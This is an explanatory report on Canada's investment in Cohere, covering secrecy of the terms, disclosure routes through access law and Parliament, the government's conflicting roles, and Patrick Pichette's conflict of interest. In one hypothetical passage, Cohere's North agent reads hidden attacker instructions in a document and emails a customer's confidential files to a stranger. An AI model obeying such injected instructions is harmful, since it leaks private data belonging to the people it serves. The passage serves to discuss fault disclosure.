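Without the terms, outsiders cannot check Carney's statement, reported by McLauchlan, that the investment is on a "commercial basis". European Union law restricts subsidies, so it has a test to distinguish them from investments. Regulators ask whether the public and private investors bought at the same time, on the same terms and at the same risk, and whether the private share was significant. Cohere's round seems to pass on timing and the size of the private share, but the terms and the risk are unknown. If Schwarz has a right to get its money back first and Ottawa doesn't, their investments differ even at the same price per share.

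Secrecy also makes the promises harder to check. If an engineer moves from Aleph Alpha's office in Heidelberg to Toronto, Cohere might count this as a new Canadian job, and outsiders can't tell whether the agreement allows this. The larger figures that MobileSyrup reported, C$4 billion and 1,500 jobs, add to the confusion because Cohere could announce good progress on its own broader plan while falling behind on what it promised the government.

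Officials who expect the public to read an agreement also have more reason to bargain hard. Ministers had already praised Cohere, so CDEV's negotiators may have been under pressure to reach a deal. But officials who fear criticism may avoid sensible but unpopular terms, such as letting Cohere miss a target in a recession. Given the pressure to reach a deal, weak bargaining seems the bigger danger.

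### Which terms would do harm if published

Disclosing the federal government's percentage stake in Cohere would do very little harm. It might reveal how much of the C$1.6 billion the government has paid so far, which taxpayers have good reason to know. If Ottawa got a discount, Cohere would want to hide it only until the last investor had signed.

The class of share may already be on the public record. Canadian company law requires a company to set out the rights of each class of shares in its articles, and anyone can get a copy from the corporate registry for a small fee. If the Series E shares carry a right to repayment before ordinary shareholders, or if the government has a golden share, the articles should show it. The company would have difficulty claiming that publishing a right would harm it if that right is already on a public register. The articles would not show who holds which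 shares or any rights that the investors agreed in a private contract.

A federal nominee to the board could not stay secret for long either, because the registry also lists directors. A veto over a sale might put off a buyer, but any serious bidder would find out about it before making an offer. If the government wants to discourage foreign bids, publishing the veto would help.

The conditions for each payment are more sensitive. If the next instalment depended on Cohere releasing a new model by June 2028 or reaching US$1 billion in recurring revenue, publishing that condition would reveal the company's plans to competitors. If Cohere then missed the target, the news might frighten customers when the company was weakest. These risks would last until the deadline passed, even if the round had already closed. Publishing a condition about jobs or computing wouldn't carry these risks, because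 the final targets for both are already public.

Publishing the penalties would make them work better. If the public knew what Cohere owed, the company would be less likely to ask ministers to waive it quietly, and ministers would be less likely to agree.

The government's strongest case for secrecy concerns the terms for selling its own stake. A buyer who knew that Ottawa had to sell by 2032 could wait for the deadline, and one who knew its minimum price would have little reason to bid higher. That risk lasts until the government has sold. But Lewis asked what would happen if Cohere itself were sold. The government could say, without revealing any price, whether it would have a veto or a right to its money back.

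Most of the agreement could therefore become public once the round closes, with the business milestones and any minimum sale price blacked out. Nobody has announced a date for the final close, but ministers could still set a disclosure date now, which would at least make it clear that they intend to publish the terms eventually.

### What the promised reports would cover

The Prime Minister's release promises "regular reporting" on Cohere's progress on its commitments, including jobs and investment in Canada. It doesn't specify who will write the reports, how often, or whether the public will see them. Presumably Cohere will write them, since it has the payroll records and computing contracts, and will send them to CDEV or a government department. If so, it owes the reports to whichever body signed the agreement, and Parliament has no automatic right to them.

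The promise is also limited to what Cohere does for Canada. It doesn't cover how much the government has paid, what its shares are worth or how it has voted them. The government could publish a short annual report of the instalments paid, the value of the shares, the net number of new jobs and the amount actually spent on computing. This would avoid the kind of gap in reporting that the Auditor General found after the car rescue.

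### Using access-to-information law

Anyone in Canada can pay C$5 and ask CDEV for the agreement under the Access to Information Act, which covers Crown corporations as well as departments. CDEV has 30 days to answer but can extend the deadline if it needs to consult others.

Under the Act, CDEV can choose whether to release information that would damage its own negotiations or the government's financial interests. But unless Cohere consents, CDEV must withhold Cohere's trade secrets, confidential business information that Cohere supplied, and anything likely to harm Cohere's competitive position or negotiations. Officials can release some of this information in the public interest, but only for reasons of health, safety or the environment, not because the investment uses public money.

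These rules still leave room for disclosure. Federal courts have generally held that a negotiated term is not information that one side "supplied". In a 2012 case brought by the drug company Merck Frosst, the Supreme Court held that a company must show a risk of harm well above a mere possibility, though it need not prove that harm is more likely than not. CDEV must also release the parts of a document that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. It would have a strong case for withholding Cohere's sales forecasts but a weak one for withholding the number of federal shares.

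Delay is a bigger obstacle. Before releasing anything that might be confidential, CDEV has to give Cohere 20 days to object, and Cohere can then go to the Federal Court. If CDEV refuses a request, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner. The commissioner can order the release, but CDEV can challenge that order in court. These disputes can last for years, so the government may have paid its last instalment before they end.

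### What Parliament can demand

A House of Commons committee can order CDEV to hand over the agreement. Neither the access law nor a confidentiality clause limits this power, so it is the strongest tool available for obtaining the terms. The government operations committee has already taken an interest in Cohere, questioning Patrick Pichette, the head of a new federal technology agency, on November 19 about his past ties to the company (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*).

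A committee cannot punish anyone who refuses to comply. It has to report the refusal to the full House, which can find the person in contempt, and a long political fight may follow. In June 2024 the House ordered the government to produce documents about Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federally funded foundation that had given money to companies in which its directors had interests. The government withheld some of the material, and the dispute blocked most other House business from late September until Parliament was prorogued (its session formally ended) the following January.

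A compromise from an earlier dispute would suit Cohere better. In 2010 the Speaker ruled that the House was entitled to uncensored documents about prisoners whom Canadian soldiers had handed over in Afghanistan. Most parties then agreed that a small group of MPs would read the documents in private, while a panel of senior jurists decided what could safely be made public. MPs could read the Cohere agreement under a similar arrangement and report whether the promises are enforceable, without revealing Cohere's product plans to competitors.

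An order needs a majority of the committee, so the Conservatives can't obtain one alone. Neither the Bloc Québécois nor the New Democratic Party seems to have taken a prominent position on the secret terms, and the Canadian Taxpayers Federation doesn't seem to have campaigned on them. An easier option for individual MPs is to submit a written question, for example about how much the government has paid Cohere, and ask for an answer within 45 days. Ministers often reply that the information is commercially confidential.

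The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses federal spending for Parliament, could also study the deal and can request information from Crown corporations. In 2023 the office estimated that the Volkswagen and Stellantis subsidies would take 20 years to pay for themselves, whereas the government had claimed less than five for Volkswagen. A similar study of the Cohere investment could test, without publishing the contract, whether the price was commercial.

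The Auditor General can examine how officials negotiated the deal and whether they are checking that Cohere keeps its promises. Auditors can read confidential documents, though they don't normally publish commercial secrets. They choose their own subjects and often report late; their report on the 2009 rescue of carmakers came out in 2014. With the same five-year delay, a report on the Cohere deal would come out in 2031, after the deadlines for Cohere's promises on jobs and computing.

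### What CDEV's accounts may reveal

CDEV's financial year ends on December 31. It has to send its annual report to the finance minister within three months, and the minister then has 15 sitting days to present it to Parliament. If CDEV holds the Cohere shares, its accounts should show roughly what it paid, what it thinks the shares are worth and how much more it has committed to invest.

Those figures may be enough to work out what percentage of Cohere CDEV owns. If CDEV had paid C$400 million by the end of December at the Series E price, it would own about 1.1%, assuming the round fills. CDEV also publishes quarterly reports, so outsiders could follow later payments. But the minister can withhold information from the documents presented to Parliament if disclosing it would cause commercial harm, and CDEV might combine Cohere with other holdings to obscure its value.

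If another federal body buys the shares, they may appear only within a much larger total in the government's accounts. Either way, accounting rules require CDEV or the government to report sums of money, not the text of contracts. Chambers could therefore learn from the accounts what the stake cost, but Lewis might still not learn whether anything stops Cohere from moving its technology abroad.

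## The state as owner, customer and regulator

Lucy Hargreaves of the think tank Build Canada raises an objection that publishing the agreement would not answer. In a remark Soltys quoted in November, she argues that Ottawa will be at once "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the companies it invests in. As an owner, the government wants Cohere's shares to rise, but as a customer it wants low prices and the freedom to switch suppliers. As a regulator, it is supposed to disregard both interests.

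### Personal and institutional conflicts

A conflict of interest exists when someone making a decision on other people's behalf has an interest that could distort the decision. A judge whose brother is on trial has a conflict even if she would rule fairly.

Canada's Conflict of Interest Act covers personal conflicts, in which a public office holder could use official powers to benefit themselves, their relatives or their friends. Hargreaves is describing an institutional conflict, in which one body has conflicting duties. The Act does not deal with this, because any profit on the Cohere shares would go to the public. The usual remedy for a personal conflict, in which an official steps aside and lets a colleague decide, does not work either, because nobody else can decide in the government's place.

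The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), already had several of these roles before the government announced any share purchase. It awarded Cohere the C$240 million for computing in March 2025. The Logic reported that ISED hosted a full-day workshop in May, where Cohere demonstrated its North software, and that by September the department was using Cohere's technology in ParlBrief, a summarization tool that other departments were testing. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies the dangers of products like Cohere's, began in the same department.

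Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI policy, also signed the government's 2025 memorandum of understanding with Cohere and speaks for the government on the share purchase. He has told MPs that Cohere's language model is "one of the best in the world", according to a House of Commons transcript.

### What the government buys from Cohere

Federal purchases from Cohere have been small so far. In the first contract to become public, Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, paid C$339,000 for a one-year licence for Command A, starting in November 2025. *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026) compared this with the C$2.17 billion that the department planned to spend on IT operations that year. The government's maximum investment in Cohere, C$1.6 billion, is about 4,700 times the value of the licence.

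The licence lets public servants use Command A in CANChat, the government's version of ChatGPT. About 11,500 employees had signed up by February, so the flat fee came to roughly C$29 each. The government has had at least one other contract with Cohere, through the Communications Security Establishment, its electronic spy agency. The agency declined to disclose that contract's value or purpose, citing national security.

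So far the government has used other AI suppliers as well as Cohere. CANChat users can also choose models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and Shared Services recommends different models for different tasks, including Cohere's for generating text and running agents. The department's list of approved suppliers for other AI tools included Microsoft and IBM but not Cohere, though the department planned to reopen the list. BetaKit's *Inside Ottawa’s cautious experiment with an AI-powered digital help desk* reports that a federal team also built a prototype search assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 despite the agreement with Cohere.

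All these choices came before the government announced that it would buy shares. Ownership changes the government's incentives, but the change is small in cash terms. If a department overpays Cohere by C$10 million, the government's 4.5% share of that money is C$450,000, so taxpayers still lose most of the overpayment.

The effect on the value of the shares could be much larger. At the Series E multiple of about 50 times recurring revenue, a new federal contract worth C$10 million a year would add C$500 million to Cohere's valuation and C$22.5 million to the value of the government's stake. Ministers could cite a paper profit that their own purchases had created. Careful investors would discount revenue from a customer that is also a shareholder, but voters might not know to do so.

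Companies considering a bid against Cohere could reasonably wonder whether the government wants its own investment to win. If some then decide not to bid, departments will have fewer products to choose from and may pay more, even if officials judge the bids fairly.

A defence purchase could connect the roles less directly. In August 2025, Canada chose two finalists for an order of up to 12 submarines: Germany's TKMS, which uses Cohere's technology, and South Korea's Hanwha. Canada's rules for large defence contracts reward bidders that bring work to Canadian companies, which gives bidders a reason to sign agreements with Cohere. This doesn't show that TKMS's work with Cohere depends on the submarine order. Hanwha signed its own preliminary agreement with Cohere in January 2026, so the federal shares gave Ottawa little reason to prefer either bidder.

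### The rules that apply to Cohere

Canada seems to have no general AI law in force. The last attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, as did a proposed privacy law in the same bill. Solomon said later that year that he would introduce new privacy legislation but would not simply revive the AI act.

Cohere still has to obey the federal privacy law of 2000, which limits how companies collect and use personal information. The Privacy Commissioner, who investigates complaints under this law, reports to Parliament rather than to a minister. This gives the commissioner some protection from a government that owns shares in the company under investigation. But the commissioner generally has to go to court to force a company to change, and ministers decide whether to propose giving the commissioner stronger powers.

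Other federal rules affect Cohere through its customers. A directive requires departments to assess the risks of automated systems that make or help make decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit. Under a guideline that takes effect in May 2027, the banking regulator will expect banks to check the models they buy from outside suppliers. Strict checks would make a Cohere model more expensive for RBC or TD to use.

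The investment gives the government a financial interest in the rules that apply to Cohere. If a new privacy law reduced Cohere's value by 10%, a full C$1.6 billion federal stake would lose about C$160 million.

Copyright is a sharper example, because a rule that helps Cohere could take money from another Canadian industry. In February 2025 a group of publishers, including the publisher of the Toronto Star, sued Cohere in New York, accusing it of using their articles without permission. Cohere called the suit frivolous. Parliament can decide whether Canadian law lets developers train models on published work without paying for it. A broad exception would reduce Cohere's costs and probably raise the value of the federal shares, but publishers would lose possible licence fees. Ministers might have good reasons to favour such an exception, but publishers would have grounds to suspect that the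 federal shares had influenced them.

Ottawa also shapes the market by deciding who qualifies for subsidies. In late November, Solomon announced a C$1 billion fund that would pay up to 80% of eligible computing costs from Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled providers, according to *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026). A start-up with an eligible bill of C$100,000 might pay only C$20,000 of it. If the government later applied a similar test to companies that sell AI models, officials would have to decide whether Cohere still counted as Canadian-controlled after buying Aleph Alpha and selling more shares to Schwarz, and the government, as a shareholder, would lose money if they decided it did not.

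Cohere has also spent about C$1 million since 2023 lobbying governments in Canada, the United States, Europe and Britain, according to the IJF, a Canadian investigative news organisation. Lobbying is legal and common, but officials who do what Cohere asks could now also increase the value of a public investment.

### If the safety institute found a serious fault

Suppose that in 2028 researchers at the Canadian AI Safety Institute discover a fault in North. If North's agent reads a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions, it follows them and emails a customer's confidential files to a stranger. AI agents are known to be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

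The institute would first notify Cohere privately and give it time to repair the software, which would be uncontroversial because publishing immediately would help attackers. In computer security, 90 days is a common deadline.

A problem would arise if Cohere missed the deadline and asked for another six months, perhaps because it was about to raise money. Cohere's published commitment to keep working with the institute doesn't establish who would decide whether to grant the extension. If the institute were still part of the industry department, the decision could pass to the department's senior civil servant and then to a minister. Cohere might also have a confidentiality agreement that limited what the institute could publish.

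If the news reduced Cohere's value by a fifth, shareholders would lose about C$7.1 billion, including C$320 million for the federal government. If the institute kept quiet, the risk would fall on Cohere's customers, including any federal departments that used North, and on the people whose records were in the files. The government would have both an investment to protect and files of its own that might leak.

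Delayed warnings are especially dangerous with a product like Cohere's, which customers can run themselves. A bank that runs its own copy has to install any repair itself, and it will do so faster if it knows why the repair is needed. Running their own copies gives customers some protection from Cohere, but it also makes them rely more on public warnings.

A fault in Command A+ would be harder to hide, because anyone can download the model and test it. Researchers at a university or another country's safety institute could report the fault without asking Ottawa. North would be harder for them to test, because Cohere does not give it away.

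The staged payments would add another difficulty if, for example, the institute found a serious fault in an unreleased Cohere product a week before CDEV was due to pay the company C$400 million. If the institute warned CDEV, taxpayers might avoid overpaying for shares, but Cohere would have a reason to stop showing the institute its unreleased products. If the institute said nothing, one part of the government would be paying a price that another part knew was too high. The agreement could avoid this by requiring Cohere to tell all its investors about serious faults before each payment. CDEV would then hear about the faults from Cohere, and the institute would not have to share its findings.

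Ministers who had called Cohere a champion would probably feel more pressure to avoid embarrassment than to avoid a financial loss. A loss of C$320 million is about half of one percent of this year's projected deficit. The risk of embarrassment already gave ministers a reason to protect the company before they decided to buy shares.

A similar dispute began in November 2007, when the federal nuclear safety regulator found that the reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, was running without required emergency power connections on two cooling pumps. A federal Crown corporation owned the reactor, which made a large part of the world's medical isotopes, and hospitals ran short while it was shut. The same minister was responsible for both the owner and the regulator. Parliament passed an emergency law to restart the reactor over the regulator's objections, and in January 2008 the government removed Linda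 Keen as the regulator's president.

The government acted at Chalk River because a shortage threatened patients, not to make a profit, and MPs of every party supported the emergency law. But Keen led a regulator with legal powers and still lost her post after a dispute over a state-owned reactor. An official at the AI Safety Institute, which began with no power to give companies orders, would be in a weaker position.

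### Patrick Pichette and Digital Transformation Canada

The conflict of interest that MPs have investigated is a personal one involving Patrick Pichette. Carney appointed him in September 2026 to run Digital Transformation Canada, the agency that now manages and buys technology for the federal government.

Pichette was chief financial officer of Google from 2008 to 2015 and later a partner at Inovia Capital, where he led investments in Cohere and several other Canadian companies (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*). He joined Cohere's board in 2025. Inovia co-led Cohere's funding round that September and is also investing in the Series E.

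Pichette also advised the government on AI. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists him, as a partner at Inovia, among the members who were to suggest ways of "scaling our champions". In a November 2025 submission, he recommended that Canada declare Cohere its "national LLM [large language model] champion, and fuel it with large-revenue contracts". He suggested that Cohere work for the tax agency, the department that pays benefits, and the military. He also wanted an AI-focused department to be able to buy technology faster and with less paperwork.

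Ten months later, Pichette was in charge of Digital Transformation Canada, an agency with much of that job. It is to buy more from Canadian technology companies and give departments a shared set of AI tools. It has absorbed Shared Services Canada, which bought the Cohere licence for CANChat. The licence ran for one year from November 2025, so any renewal would have come due under Pichette's agency, within weeks of Carney's announcement about the shares.

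On November 19, Conservative members of the House of Commons government operations committee questioned whether Pichette stood to benefit from federal support for Cohere. Dan Mazier asked about the 2025 submission. McIntyre reported that Pichette acknowledged knowing about the investment talks between Cohere and the government during the summer, before he took the job. Pichette said he had left Cohere's board when he became a public official, had not been in contact with the company since and had played no part in Inovia's latest investment.

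Pichette told the committee that he was working for C$1 a year and planned to give a government stipend to charity, according to CP24's *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026). He had resigned from Inovia but was still a "passive shareholder", and expected to put his Inovia investments in a blind trust "in the coming weeks". The agency's new chief operating officer would make decisions about Cohere. Pichette said he had no idea whether Inovia still had money in Cohere, although Cohere had publicly named Inovia as an investor three weeks earlier.

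Some of the Conservatives' concern rests on undisputed facts. Pichette urged the government to give Cohere large contracts while his firm, Inovia, was an investor in the company. He then took charge of federal technology purchases, and he still had a financial interest in Inovia when he testified. If that interest includes any of Inovia's Cohere shares, he would gain from a rise in Cohere's value. Nobody seems to have published the size of the interest or which Inovia funds it covers.

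Nobody has published evidence that Pichette used his office to help Cohere. CDEV, not his agency, negotiated the share purchase. He knew about the talks, but directors normally hear about a company's plans to raise money. The timing is more awkward because the government's talks with Cohere probably overlapped with its talks with Pichette about the job, though an overlap would not show that one influenced the other.

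Like Pichette, several other task force members urged the government to pick a few AI companies to champion, according to Hemmadi (2026). Some also came from companies that had something to gain. They included Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, who advised on safety and public trust, and Louis Têtu of the software company Coveo, with which the government later signed a memorandum like Cohere's. The Liberals had promised an office of digital transformation in the spring 2025 election, months before Pichette's submission, so the government did not create the agency at his request.

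### What the blind trust and the handover can do

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets and doesn't tell the owner what happens to them. The owner can't favour a company if they don't know whether they still own part of it. But they know what they put in, and the trustee may not be able to sell it quickly. A stake in a venture capital firm or its funds can take years to sell, while shares in large public companies take minutes. Until the trustee sells, Pichette could reasonably assume he still has the interest and would gain if Cohere did well.

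For this reason, the federal ethics commissioner required Carney to have a conflict of interest screen as well as a blind trust. The country's most senior civil servant and Carney's chief of staff run the screen, keeping him away from decisions that could affect his former holdings. The chief of staff told a parliamentary committee that the screen was there to stop Carney from making a decision he knew would benefit one of those companies, according to a transcript from Government of Canada Publications.

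Pichette's arrangement has the same two parts, but a chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive. This one would decide whether to buy from a company that the chief executive had recommended to the whole government. A minister or an official outside the agency could more easily refuse.

The handover might also not cover decisions that help Cohere without naming it. If Pichette's agency required departments to use Canadian language models for sensitive files, Cohere would probably win most of that work because it has no close Canadian rival. A decision to drop Google's model from CANChat could help Cohere too. A useful screen would cover any rule on which AI models departments may buy, but buying more from Canadian technology companies is a large part of what Carney hired Pichette to do.

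Someone also has to check that officials step aside. At Sustainable Development Technology Canada, the federally funded foundation whose grants led to the 2024 fight over documents, board members declared conflicts but often did not recuse themselves, according to an MP's account of the minutes on openparliament.ca. Navdeep Bains, the minister responsible at the time, replied that he had not received that information. Pichette told MPs that he was working closely with the ethics commissioner, which is better than relying on his own judgment. A public list of the decisions he had handed over would let others check too.

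The Conflict of Interest Act generally gives senior appointees 120 days to divest assets it bars them from keeping. If that period began on September 3, it ends around January 1, 2027, so Pichette's deadline had not passed when he testified in November.

### Solomon's answer and the available remedies

Soltys put Hargreaves's objection to Solomon on *The BetaKit Podcast*. According to Soltys's written account of the interview, Solomon defended the stakes as part of a broader strategy to stop AI companies from leaving Canada. That is a reason for the government to become an owner, but it doesn't explain how the government will judge Cohere's bids fairly or decide when to disclose a fault in the company's software.

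The table lists four ways to keep the roles apart.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate body holds the shares | Ministers who buy from or regulate Cohere also manage the investment | CDEV negotiated the deal, but nobody has announced who will hold the shares |
| Blind trust and recusal | An official could profit from his own decisions | Pichette has promised both, and the trust was unfinished on November 19 |
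| Open tenders | Departments favour a company the government partly owns | Departments use several suppliers, but no special rule for Cohere is public |
| Independent safety testing | Ministers delay bad news about their own investment | No published guarantee of independence |

Having CDEV hold the shares would help most with everyday decisions. A procurement official would not report to anyone responsible for Cohere's share price, and CDEV's managers would not have to worry about whether CANChat worked. The separation does not extend to cabinet, because the same ministers are responsible for CDEV, federal purchases and new laws. It also depends on limiting what information is shared, since CDEV might learn things useful to Cohere if it could read rivals' confidential bids.

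Open tenders conflict with another federal policy. Hemmadi reported in September that Ottawa had promised in its June AI strategy to be a "strategic anchor customer" for AI companies. An anchor customer buys early and in quantity to help a company grow. If a tender is open only to Canadian developers of large language models, Cohere may be the only serious bidder. If it is open to everyone, Google or OpenAI may win, and the government will have done little to support Cohere.

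A fair compromise would be to open the tender to foreign companies and give Canadian ones a fixed, published advantage, such as 10 points out of 100. The government could then see what the preference cost. Officials could also score the models' answers without knowing which company's model wrote them. For example, they might compare four summaries of the same benefit application in English and French. A simpler check is already possible in CANChat, where public servants choose between models. If the government published how often they chose each one, taxpayers could see whether Cohere's was popular.

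Independent testing needs the most work. In *Privatization with a Canadian Flag*, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union that represents federal IT workers, called for independent oversight of AI and criticized the government's "secretive approach". The union has its own interest here, because it wants its members to build AI tools that might otherwise come from outside companies.

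Parliament could give the safety institute the same independence as the Privacy Commissioner, with a head whom ministers could not easily dismiss. That would require legislation and probably take years, whereas a publication rule would be quicker. The institute could announce now that it will publish every serious fault it finds 90 days after telling the developer, and that only a named outside expert can grant an extension. If the rule applied equally to Cohere, Google and OpenAI, no minister would have to decide whether to release a report that could reduce the value of the government's shares.
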